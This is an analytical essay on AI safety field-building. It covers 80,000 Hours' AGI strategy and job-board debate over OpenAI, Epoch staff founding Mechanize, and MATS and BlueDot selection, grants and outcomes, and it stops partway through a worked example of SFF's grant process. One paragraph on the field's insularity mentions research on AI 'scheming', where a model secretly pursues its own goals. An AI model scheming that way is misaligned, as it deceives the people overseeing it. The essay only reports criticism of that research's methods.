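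According to 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), old articles would stay on the website, but readers shouldn't expect new ones on topics unrelated to AGI. Jobs in other areas would have to meet a higher standard to appear on the job board. The staff would still publish a general career guide, partly because it was nearly finished and they had a book deal. They conceded that other causes would become more neglected and pointed people to organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

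Some readers objected to the change. One worried that 80,000 Hours would lose credibility for years if AI levelled off at impressive but not transformative abilities, and suggested a separate organisation for the AI work. A newcomer to effective altruism thought the change might be right but disliked how little say the community had in it. An adviser that believes one problem matters far more than the others is more honest if it says so, but a student who hasn't decided between malaria and AI now gets advice from people who have largely made that choice.

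80,000 Hours changed the forecast behind the decision in early 2026, replacing "by 2030" with "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. A delay of a few years gives people more time to train, but it hasn't changed the organisation's direction. 80,000 Hours says its May 2026 strategy covers AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power and biological attacks made possible by AI. In its 2025 announcement, it promised to identify signs that the plan was failing but didn't name any. Open Philanthropy had similarly left failure undefined in its questions about OpenAI.

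### Counting changed careers

80,000 Hours reports in *Work with us* that more than 10 million people have read its work, and that more than 3,000 have told it they significantly changed their career plans as a result. That is about three in every 10,000 readers. The organisation also cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists, in which 59% said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in the movement and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good.

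These answers are evidence that the advice reaches people who act on it, but they probably exaggerate its effect. The survey missed people who found 80,000 Hours unconvincing and never joined the movement, and those who did join may misremember what persuaded them. Someone might read an 80,000 Hours article, take a BlueDot course, talk to a friend and then win a place at MATS. If each organisation asks whether it made a difference, the person can truthfully say yes to all three, and the same career is counted three times. Without 80,000 Hours, the SaferAI recruit might have seen the advertisement a week later, or the employer might have hired someone nearly as good.

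Jobs are easier to verify than changes of mind. In its latest survey of employers, 80,000 Hours contacted 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements through its job board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates. Employers also reported more weak applicants than in 2024, although their median satisfaction stayed at eight out of ten. 80,000 Hours expects its count of placements to be too low, because it often hears about hires late or not at all. But its influence on the placements it does count may be exaggerated, and there's no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

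The headhunting team has used a stricter test, which is more useful to a donor than a count of 10 million readers. In the first part of 2025 it counted 15 cases in which an employer hired someone who hadn't applied by another route and wasn't otherwise being considered. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 hires in which a search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches.

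80,000 Hours has found that audience size can be a misleading measure of success. It spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsored YouTube videos, and its newsletter list doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, to about 563,000 subscribers. An internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising people as cheaply as the staff wanted. They cut the marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

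Outsiders can't repeat most of this analysis. 80,000 Hours has said that much of its data contains personal details or comes from other people's unpublished work. It nearly didn't publish its 2025 review, because it wasn't raising money, and it warned that the short version was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be". Even so, 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* describes that review and earlier ones as more in-depth than the updates that have replaced them.

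80,000 Hours could run a better test fairly cheaply. It gets seven applications for every call, so it could draw lots among the borderline applicants, advise the winners, and compare their jobs with those of the losers two years later. This would show how often a call changes someone's career, but not whether the change was good, which is what people dispute when the new job is at an AI company.

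### Should safety-minded people work at AI companies?

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives arguments for and against joining the companies that build the most capable models. One argument for joining is that a safety researcher inside a company may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than one outside. Another is that somebody has to protect the models from theft and write the rules for releasing them, and it's easier to write workable rules with access to the people who will follow them.

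A company that takes the risks seriously may also influence its rivals. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its safety precautions to how capable its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within about a year. Individual employees can complain, warn the public or resign. 80,000 Hours is doubtful about employees' influence, though, and says that wanting to change a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

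Finally, people learn a lot at these companies, and having worked at one helps them get other jobs. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted applied this argument even to jobs that make AI more capable. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge that group by about 0.017%. The expert thought that the same person, once trained, could add far more to the much smaller field of safety. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in this argument but is wary of it, because people could use it to justify almost any harmful job.

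The main argument against joining is that most jobs at these companies speed up AI development. Sales, fundraising and communications do this as well as research, because a more successful company can build larger models sooner. Safety work can too, as training on human feedback arguably did, but 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. It admits that people disagree sharply about which research does.

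80,000 Hours isn't convinced by applicants who reply that someone else will take the job if they turn it down. A company offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, and high salaries suggest that good staff are scarce. The applicants' argument could also apply to safety research. If a replacement would do nearly all the harm of a capabilities researcher, a replacement might do nearly all the good of a safety researcher too, and advice about either job would then matter little.

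Another argument is that if companies slow down now while the supply of computer chips keeps growing, progress could be more abrupt later, when AI systems are more dangerous. This is possible, but it depends on the chips arriving on schedule even when the companies that buy them are advancing more slowly.

Critics also worry that the job may change employees' views and make it harder for them to leave or speak out. New employees spend their days with colleagues who mostly believe in the company. Much of their pay may come in shares, and leaving early can be expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try for other roles instead. It advises employees to keep friends outside the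 company and enough savings to quit. This advice is sensible, but the employees who need it most may not notice that their views have changed.

### One hundred people advised

Suppose an adviser speaks to 100 people. Seventy do what they would have done anyway. Another 24 go into safety work and 6 take jobs building more capable AI, and without the advice all 30 would have done something unrelated to AI. Count the expected good done by one safety worker as 1 unit, and call the expected harm done by one of the six h. Then

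total = 24 × 1 − 6 × h

The advice does 18 units of net good if h is 1, none if h is 4, and 36 units of net harm if h is 10. In all three cases, the adviser has done the same work and a survey would record 30 changed careers.

Nobody has a good estimate of h. The expert who compared one researcher with the whole NeurIPS crowd would make it small, and might make it negative if several of the six later moved into safety with better skills. Someone who thinks that a few exceptional engineers determine how fast AI advances, or that losing any month of preparation is very harmful, would make it large. The 24 might also be worth less than 24 units, because safety work isn't certain to do good. But careful people disagree most about h, and whether the adviser should be proud of the total or alarmed by it depends on h.

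### The call to drop OpenAI

In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (July 2024), Raemon argued that effective altruist organisations should stop giving OpenAI free help with recruitment. According to Raemon, OpenAI had provided nothing close to the computing power it promised in 2023 for alignment, then disbanded the team meant to use it. Raemon also pointed to the agreements that had silenced former staff and to safety researchers who had left because they no longer trusted the company. Raemon thought a few people might still do good there if they knew exactly what they were getting into, but didn't think a job board was a suitable way to find them.

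Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but said the board recommends roles and doesn't endorse employers. After the news of the previous month, he had limited the OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. This was a change from February 2024, when a colleague had said that even non-safety jobs at AI labs could be the best step for some readers, and had called this the core reason for listing them.

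Raemon asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI used the label "alignment" for work that mainly improved its products, and thought one research role then on the board was probably an example. Barnes relied largely on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, which he didn't expect to be plain lies. He would change his mind if a team's published research didn't match its description. This test is reasonable but slow, because someone may have to work there for a year before there's any research to compare. It also wouldn't identify a well-meaning team that never gets the computing power it needs.

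Another participant doubted that anyone who would do good work at OpenAI needed 80,000 Hours to tell them it was hiring, since they had surely heard of the company. The listing might persuade someone undecided to apply, the participant argued, but then it would be working as an endorsement despite the disclaimers. Barnes responded to the general criticism by rewriting the disclaimers. Others wanted a separate section of the board for jobs at employers that 80,000 Hours couldn't simply vouch for. One compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which fails at its job if it won't publish bad ratings.

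The invented example helps show how these positions differ. Suppose that listing only safety and security roles reduces the number of people who end up building more capable AI from six to two, because some still gradually move into that work after they join. Suppose also that removing AI companies from the listings altogether reduces that number to zero but loses six of the safety workers.

| Jobs listed at AI companies | In safety work | Building more capable AI | Total if h = 1 | Total if h = 3 | Total if h = 10 |
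|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 24 | 6 | 18 | 6 | −36 |
| Safety and security only | 24 | 2 | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| None | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

On these numbers, Barnes's policy is best if h is below 3, and removing the companies is best if h is above that. If the sceptical participant is right that the best candidates don't need the listing, removing the companies might lose only two safety workers, and would then be better whenever h is above 1. The decision also depends on how many good safety workers find these jobs only because of the board, which 80,000 Hours could learn by asking them.

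### The advice in late 2026

80,000 Hours last made major changes to its article on AI companies in August 2024. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that events over the previous year had made the staff more concerned about these jobs. The tone changed modestly, with the 2023 version saying that "many roles" had high potential for reducing risk and the later version saying "some roles".

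In September 2026, the article's verdict on working at a frontier AI company was still "it's complicated". It recommends avoiding most jobs in capabilities research, business, marketing and operations unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about its influence. It favours safety, security and some policy roles, and advises readers to check a company's spending and conduct as well as its promises. It suggests government institutes, nonprofits and universities as alternatives, but still links to a list of openings at frontier companies.

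The article is two years old, which is a long time for this subject. Its ranking of companies by safety dates from when Meta was among the four leaders and xAI was only a contender, and the article warns that it may become outdated quickly. Readers who want to know whether a company deserves their help today will have to find most of the evidence themselves.

80,000 Hours has also begun to address people who already have these jobs. Its 2026 page *What should you do next?* invites staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI to seek advice, and tells them that their influence may soon disappear. It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees questioned the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are about people who left. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo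 co-wrote *AI 2027*. These examples support the claim that AI companies are good places to gain expertise and standing, but only the first is evidence that people can change a company from inside.

### Epoch and Mechanize

People also move in the other direction. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to start a company called Mechanize. Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch in 2022, wrote that the company would help bring about "the full automation of all work", as PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’* reports. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise, along with tests and training data, all of which would help make AI more capable.

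Epoch's money came mostly from safety donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $13.3 million in grants from Coefficient Giving before that month. The founders had spent those years studying what makes AI improve and what holds it back. That knowledge is useful to a government trying to prepare, and also to a company trying to remove the obstacles.

The announcement quickly drew a mostly hostile response online (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, Fortune). Besiroglu had added up the world's wages and put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year. He later said the company would focus on office work, since manual jobs need robots. One critic expressed great respect for the founders' work at Epoch but was sad to see them chase what the critic called a gigantic prize for companies, according to dev.ua. Besiroglu replied that people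 would be richer if AI agents did all the jobs. Arab Times reported that a director at Epoch joked about receiving a "comms crisis" as a birthday present.

Besiroglu's answer is about wealth, but the donors were mainly worried about catastrophe. A world in which machines do all the work could be very rich and still lose control of them, so even if he is right about incomes, he hasn't addressed the risk the donors gave money to reduce. A better defence is that large AI companies might have built the same training environments a few months later, in which case the three founders may have changed little. This is the replaceability argument, which is weaker for people with rare expertise.

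It is harder to say that anyone broke a promise to donors. Epoch AI says its staff disagree about whether AI progress is good for the world and that it takes no side as an organisation. It accepts that some of its projects may speed AI up, and it has worked for AI companies, including on a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. A donor to such a group is paying for reliable public data, which remain useful after the researchers leave. Coefficient seems to have taken this view. It gave Epoch another $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched, though it may have agreed to that grant earlier. It gave a further $22.7 million in October 2026.

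The departures still count against the grants. Epoch's grants may have produced many people who help the world prepare and three who work on automating it. In the terms of the invented example, a donor with a high estimate of h would subtract a lot for those three. Funders can't reasonably forbid researchers to change employers, and an agreement that tried to would look somewhat like the ones OpenAI used. But before making a grant, funders can ask what the staff would do if they came to believe that faster AI was good for the world.

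## MATS and BlueDot Impact: training people for the field

Most people who decide to work on AI risk need some training before an employer will hire them. Two nonprofits provide much of it. BlueDot Impact teaches short online courses to thousands of people a year, while MATS accepts far fewer, and each does research with an experienced mentor for several months. Coefficient Giving helps fund both.

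### How MATS chooses and trains its fellows

MATS runs three programmes a year. The summer 2026 programme was the largest it had run, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. About 2,200 people applied, or roughly 18 for each place.

Applicants first described their background and chose the kinds of research that interested them. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. MATS then used a language model to grade the rest, and about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* gives the formula for experimental research:

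score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical mark, and software engineering and mathematics made up the rest. MATS also reduced an applicant's research mark by 15% if their experience was adjacent to the work they applied for, and by 40% if it was distant from it.

Suppose the marks are out of ten. An excellent researcher from a distant field who scores 9 gets 2.7 points for research (0.50 × 9 × 0.60). Someone with directly relevant experience who scores 6 gets 3.0, and ranks higher if their other marks are equal. That may be right for a programme of a few weeks, which leaves little time to learn a new subject, but it favours people who already know the field's questions.

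The summer programme lasted 12 weeks and the autumn one 10. MATS says some mentors focus on technical details and others on the general direction of the work, and that they differ in how often they meet their fellows. Each fellow also has a research manager. In the 12-week version, fellows write a research plan and later present a poster at a symposium. More than 80% then get an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month, according to MATS.

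### BlueDot's courses and grants

BlueDot grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Its first course, in 2022, had about 400 participants. BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and more than 10,000 have taken a course, according to its *About us*. The courses are free. Most people start with one on AGI strategy and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks.

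BlueDot participants read set texts and discuss them in groups with a facilitator. In 2022 BlueDot mostly didn't know who had attended or done the reading. It now tracks both, breaks up groups with low attendance, and tests facilitators in a mock discussion before hiring them. Running a course used to take one person three months full-time, and automation has reduced that to about a fifth of one person's time. This is why BlueDot can grow much faster than MATS, where every fellow needs a mentor's attention.

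BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that the first 77 grants came to just over $50,000 and that most paid a few hundred dollars for computing. Excluding grants to start new projects, Manifund counted $9.15 million across 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, nearly all of them made that year. Later that month, BlueDot's *Grants* listed four types of grant.

| Type of grant | Total awarded | Number | Average |
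|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid, for small projects and events | $4.3m | 1,359 | about $3,200 |
| Career transition | $5.3m | 84 | about $63,000 |
| Media | $803,000 | 11 | about $73,000 |
| Seed, for new projects and organisations | $1.5m | 19 | about $79,000 |

Career transition grants are about 6% of grants but 45% of the money, so the number of grants is a poor guide to where the money goes.

Coefficient Giving used to run a similar programme for people changing careers. It says that in May 2026 it began judging applications jointly with BlueDot but kept the final decision. On 4 September it handed the programme over to BlueDot, with a grant to support it.

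An applicant to BlueDot submits recent work, milestones, a budget and an explanation of how their plans could reduce catastrophic risk. BlueDot may consult an expert or a referee, and it interviews the most promising applicants. Recipients must work full-time on their career transition and report every week. If they find a full-time job early, they return the unspent money. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD, which it considers an indirect route for most people.

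BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* says applicants must explain what the money would change, such as how soon they could start or how ambitious they could be, but needn't show that they would be stuck without it. This is fair to applicants, since few people can prove what they would otherwise have done. But it means that BlueDot can't count all 84 recipients as people it brought into the field.

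The handover also means that people whom BlueDot turns down can no longer get a second opinion by applying to Coefficient's programme, because Coefficient now sends them to BlueDot. Other options are harder to use. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers transition grants of up to $500,000, but people can approach it only by email.

### What happened to the graduates

BlueDot's most detailed public study of its results covers one course from 2022. The course received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. From their applications, BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. It later looked through their LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and writing, and sent them a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123, or 36%, were by then working on AI safety more or less full-time.

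That is an increase of 105 people, but 85 of them had already wanted to work in the field when they applied, according to BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plans, and BlueDot believed that most of them wouldn't have entered the field without the course. The course cost about £150,000 in total, or about £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20.

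The split makes this study better than a simple count of graduates, but it had no comparison group, and BlueDot judged its own results and gave no response rate for the survey. ChatGPT came out between the course and the survey, and public interest in AI risk grew quickly, so some of the 20 might have changed their minds anyway. But some of the 85 might have given up without help. BlueDot could have compared participants with the 108 applicants who didn't get a place. Those applicants were probably weaker on average, but if a fifth of them had also entered the field, the course's 36% would look much less impressive.

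BlueDot's current claims are harder to assess. BlueDot says on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". If this applied to all 10,000 people who have taken a course, it would mean 2,500 new jobs, about as many as BlueDot thinks exist in the whole field. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* puts the number of former participants now working on making AI go well at "100s". Both claims can be true if many participants never finish, or if an impactful role can be in another field. But BlueDot doesn't explain how it calculated the 25%, and a donor shouldn't use it to estimate how many people the courses add to AI safety.

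MATS reports a much higher share, with 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 working directly on AI safety or security. It also reports that 10% of them have co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active. Leaving out recent graduates makes sense, since many are still on extensions. But MATS selected people who already had strong skills and a clear interest in the subject, and many would have entered the field without the program.

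In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey. MATS had trained more than 450 people by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme, so perhaps a quarter of alumni answered. People who are doing well are more likely to reply. If 90% of those who answered worked in AI safety but only half of the others did, the share among all alumni would be about 60%. The unsigned analysis of the survey acknowledges this bias and calls the results an upper bound on MATS's impact. Its commentary and its table give different shares for people working at safety organisations, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

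MATS could get a better answer from records it already keeps. Mentors rank applicants, and some of those just below the cutoff go on a waiting list. Comparing the later jobs of people who barely got in with those of people who barely missed would serve the same purpose as a lottery among 80,000 Hours' borderline applicants. The comparison would be less informative about the strongest applicants, who might do well with or without the program.

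### How large is the field?

In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated that roughly two to three thousand people were working full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot's *Startup studio*, written when BlueDot had five staff, put the number at about 2,000.

Neither estimate comes with a method, so the difference between them isn't evidence of growth. The totals depend heavily on who counts. A researcher at MIRI clearly does, but it is less obvious whether to include an engineer who makes a company's chatbot refuse harmful requests or a civil servant who spends half the week on AI rules. BlueDot also has a reason to prefer a narrow definition, because the case for training more people is stronger if the field is small. A rough figure of a few thousand is still useful for some purposes, such as estimating that the 123 people from the 2022 course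 would be about 4% to 6% of the field.

BlueDot believes that the field needs 100,000 people by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. It had 2,500 in October 2026, so it would have to grow by a factor of about 2.4 every year to reach that number by the end of 2030. MATS alone, with three programmes a year of 120 fellows each, would take about 270 years to train the missing 97,500. If the target is realistic at all, most of the new people would have to learn on the job, at organisations that mostly don't exist yet.

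### The cost of one more researcher

A hypothetical fellowship trains 100 people at $40,000 each. Afterwards 80 of them work in the field, but 40 of those would have done so without the fellowship.

cost per additional person = $4,000,000 ÷ (80 − 40) = $100,000

Dividing by all 80 gives $50,000, half the true cost per additional person. The result depends heavily on how many would have come anyway, which nobody observes. If 60 would have, each additional person costs $200,000, and if only 20 would have, the cost is about $67,000. A programme that admits only people already committed to the field will have an excellent placement rate but may still be an expensive way to enlarge the field.

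The calculation also has to account for displaced candidates. Suppose 20 of the 40 additional people take jobs that would otherwise have gone to equally good candidates, who then leave the field. The field has then gained 20 people, at a cost of $200,000 each.

It can also undervalue a programme, because bringing someone in sooner has some value. One alumnus told MATS that the fellowship had sped up their progress by more than six months. If the 40 additional people each work in the field for five years, and the 40 who would have come anyway start half a year earlier, the first group adds 200 years of work and the second adds 20. Counting both lowers the cost of an extra year from $20,000 to about $18,000. So BlueDot is right to count the people it accelerated, but unless the delay would have been long, most of the value comes from those who wouldn't have come at all. Better training may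 matter more than speed, though it is harder to measure.

The invented $40,000 is probably too low for MATS. According to MATS, a summer 2026 fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, not counting housing, travel, and staff and mentor time. At $7,680 a month, an extension adds $46,000 to $92,000 in stipends alone.

Lowering the stipend might save MATS money on each fellow but raise the amount it spends for each researcher who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field. In its 2024 study of alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. But they had already benefited from the programme when they answered, and those who could afford to work for nothing may also be the people who would have entered the field anyway.

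### Too few mentors and jobs

The objection about other people's jobs is serious because employers in AI safety can't easily hire everyone who finishes a course or fellowship. Some field-builders complain that newcomers hear they can become researchers by taking a short series of courses, then discover how few get a place at MATS or a job afterwards.

MATS has found evidence for part of this complaint. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who described plenty of talented beginners and too few senior people to supervise them. Even an organisation with money to spend can only give each senior researcher a few juniors before supervision gets worse. So employers look for people who need little guidance, and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. Some larger organisations also had room for more staff but couldn't get permission to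 hire them.

These were interviews with a chosen group rather than a quantitative survey, and more of them covered the technical side than the policy side. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial way into jobs. Still, the main finding is inconvenient for a training organisation, because it implies that more trainees won't help much unless somebody can supervise them. Training a fellow makes the shortage of supervisors slightly worse now, even if that fellow eases it by becoming a mentor in three years.

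AI may reduce the number of junior jobs further. Employers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because they notice poorly designed code that juniors often accept. These employers expect to need fewer people for routine technical work within two to five years. Most technical teams currently want researchers who can quickly run experiments on an existing line of work, but most expect people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. A programme that trains people for today's vacancies could therefore prepare them for jobs that may soon disappear.

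A reader asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 study. The reply was that nobody had done so formally, though the categories of researcher still seemed sound. Predictions that haven't been formally checked are a weak basis for planning a workforce, but the advice to develop independent judgement is probably safe in most futures.

MATS responds to the shortage mainly by making better use of mentors. Research managers take over some of the guidance, and long extensions give fellows time to become more independent. The people MATS interviewed wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as speed and research judgement, because ordinary academic references told them little. Some wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Others found even three months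 too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Both groups may be right about the jobs they are filling, since an employer can probably judge coding much faster than the ability to choose a good question.

### Too many researchers?

Another criticism is that the field trains too many researchers and too few people to manage them or turn their work into policy. The employers in MATS's interviews wanted more people who could run projects across organisations. They also met technically strong policy candidates who didn't know which government agencies exist or how officials make rules. People can't learn much of that by reading, so some fellowships place them in government.

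The selection formula for experimental research gives soft skills a weight of 15%, so it wouldn't be a good way to find managers. MATS also has policy tracks, and in autumn 2026 it added a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building (MATS, *Autumn 2026*). BlueDot runs a governance course and a five-day programme for founders. The 50 people who have been through the founders' programme have raised more than $10 million from outside funders, although some might have raised money without the programme. These changes suggest that both organisations accept at least part of the criticism.

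But a track for field-builders invites a different complaint, that recruiters mostly recruit more recruiters. In October 2026 BlueDot's Chris Strahle published an essay, *If you are awesome at technical work, do talent*. Such advice is attractive because a researcher who switches to recruiting might bring in two good people a year who wouldn't otherwise have come, replacing their own work twice over by the end of the first year. If both recruits also become recruiters, though, the field has one fewer researcher and no new research from the recruits. And if the recruits compete for the same few supervised posts, the researcher's departure has removed a possible supervisor.

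BlueDot argues that talent is the field's bottleneck. MATS's interviews support this only if talent means people with experience. A strong researcher may be worth more at a training programme than in a laboratory if they help judge applicants or supervise projects, but probably not if they spend the year advertising introductory courses. Judging applicants and supervising projects need someone who knows what good research looks like. BlueDot had 20 staff in October 2026, up from six half a year earlier, and plans to have around 50 within a year, so it will soon face this choice many times in its hiring.

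Measuring success by headcount makes these problems worse, because the number of people trained or placed rises whether or not they do anything useful. MATS also reports more direct measures of the work, including more than 150 papers and about 7,800 citations. But a paper can gather citations because it makes AI more capable or addresses a question popular in the field.

BlueDot has started to describe its aims in terms of problems as well as numbers. In November 2026 Li-Lian Ang, a staff member, published the essay *Don't just get a job, solve the problem*. BlueDot now lists specific projects it wants someone to take on with a seed grant. These guide a newcomer better than a target of 100,000 does, because people can see whether a project succeeds or fails. In early November, however, all ten projects on the list were in biosecurity, and BlueDot had not yet added its AI safety projects.

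### How one outlook spreads

Ahmed and co-authors studied the whole system that a newcomer passes through, including forums, career advice and research. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and the risk of human extinction have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace how its outlook spreads through four kinds of activity.

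Community-building happens through online forums and career advisers. A student worried about AI reads the forums, then gets advice from people who read the same forums. Forecasting gives the community shared estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and what it might do. Researchers turn the community's concerns into technical problems, often using terms that began on the forums. Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on questions the community has chosen. Members later take their ideas into jobs at technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

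This account fits much of what MATS and BlueDot do. BlueDot's course gives thousands of people the same first readings, and BlueDot requires grant applicants to explain how their work connects to catastrophic risk. MATS's formula gives extra credit for relevant experience, and employers most trust references from researchers they already know. There is a good reason for each practice, but together they make it easier for people who share the field's usual assumptions to enter it than for people who object to those assumptions.

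Ahmed and co-authors describe how a shared outlook forms, but their account doesn't show whether the outlook is wrong. Climate scientists also share training and conferences, and they hold a broadly common view of their subject mostly because the evidence supports it. The worry is stronger in AI safety because evidence about future catastrophes is thin, so people have less to correct them if they all make the same mistake.

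A result by the social scientist Scott Page, known as the diversity prediction theorem, explains the cost. For any group whose members each estimate some number:

(error of the group's average)² = average of (each member's error)² − spread of the estimates

The spread here is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose an AI system will take ten years to build. If two forecasters both guess six, the spread is zero, and each forecaster and the group's average are wrong by four years. If one guesses six and the other fourteen, each is still wrong by four years, but their average is exactly right. The average squared error (16) minus the spread (16) gives the group's squared error, which is zero.

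The theorem implies that disagreement improves the group's forecast only if it adds more to the spread than to the average error. A third forecaster who knows nothing and guesses 200 increases the spread, but increases the average error even more. A training programme should therefore look for people who are equally competent but have learned to think about the problem differently. MATS's 40% reduction for distant research experience works against this.

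### Distance from universities

Universities could supply some of those people, but much of the field has developed outside them. Many safety researchers share their work first on LessWrong or the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Even researchers who work in alignment have to win the trust of existing members to join the Forum.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* collects this and other complaints about the field. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also largely funds the field, which, if anything, makes the criticism more credible.

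Language processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't follow mainstream conferences. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work. That could mean researchers followed a fashion for too long, or that they can change course when results disappoint.

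A group of researchers raised a similar worry about studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. They compared these studies to the ape language experiments of 50 years ago, in which researchers who hoped to find language read too much into the apes' behavior. They also pointed out that most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who all expect very powerful AI soon. They still take the risk seriously and want the research to continue with stricter methods.

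The field's defenders have good reasons for working outside academia. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, likens to three years in other fields. Training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips in 2025, far more than any university could afford. Peer review in computer science also works badly. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them were using ChatGPT to do their reviews that a major conference condemned the practice.

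These arguments justify publishing quickly, but not skipping outside review afterwards. A funder could pay a few academics with no ties to the field to review its most influential papers, which would cost little compared with a cohort of fellows. Training programmes could also recruit more mentors from universities, where, according to Transformer, AI safety has become very popular with students. That might ease the shortage of supervisors, although professors would need time to learn which problems matter, and some would disagree with the field about that.

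BlueDot's reluctance to fund PhDs makes more sense if powerful AI arrives within a few years. If it takes fifteen years, the field will have fewer people who can supervise doctoral students, sit on university hiring committees or persuade other scientists that its findings are sound.

### Lightcone closes its office

Shared offices, another form of field-building, give researchers a place to work and daily contact with one another. Lightcone Infrastructure ran one for people working on AI safety and closed it in 2023. This appears to be the programme that, according to Campos and Schiff, Lightcone ended because it feared accelerating AI.

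An office could do that without anyone in it intending to. People who share an office exchange research ideas and hear about jobs, and some of those ideas and jobs make AI more capable. To address its concern, Lightcone would have needed to know what the office's users went on to do and how much of that depended on the office, information that is also missing from most studies of courses and fellowships. Measuring how many researchers used the office, or how much more they got done, would not have been enough, because a productive office would have accelerated harmful work along with useful work.

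## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund: other ways to decide grants

At most of the funders described so far, one grantmaker investigates a project and one or two colleagues approve the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead recruits a temporary group of evaluators for each round and uses software to calculate grant amounts from their opinions. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers scored each application and funded those with a high enough average score. Both methods combine several people's judgement, but they favour different projects.

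### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, and the S stands for "simulation", according to SFF. Each evaluator, whom SFF calls a recommender, draws a curve for each applicant instead of voting or proposing a sum. The curve shows how much good another dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant has already received.

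The software then lets the evaluators take turns. At each turn, it allocates a small amount to the applicant to whom that evaluator most values giving another dollar. The evaluators vote on which applicants to discuss and can revise their curves until the last meeting (SFF, 2023). The funders also draw curves showing how much they value letting each evaluator direct more money. They can adjust the final amounts and fund projects that were rejected in the process.

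Suppose two evaluators, Ann and Bo, have $300,000 to divide among a theory group, a training course and a newsletter. The software works in steps of $50,000. The table shows how much each evaluator values an applicant's first $50,000, second $50,000 and so on, regardless of who directs the money.

| Applicant | Ann's values | Bo's values |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, 9, 8, 4, 2, 0 | 0 throughout |
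| Training course | 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Newsletter | 0 throughout | 9, 5, 2, 0, 0, 0 |

Ann goes first.

| Turn | Evaluator | $50,000 goes to | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
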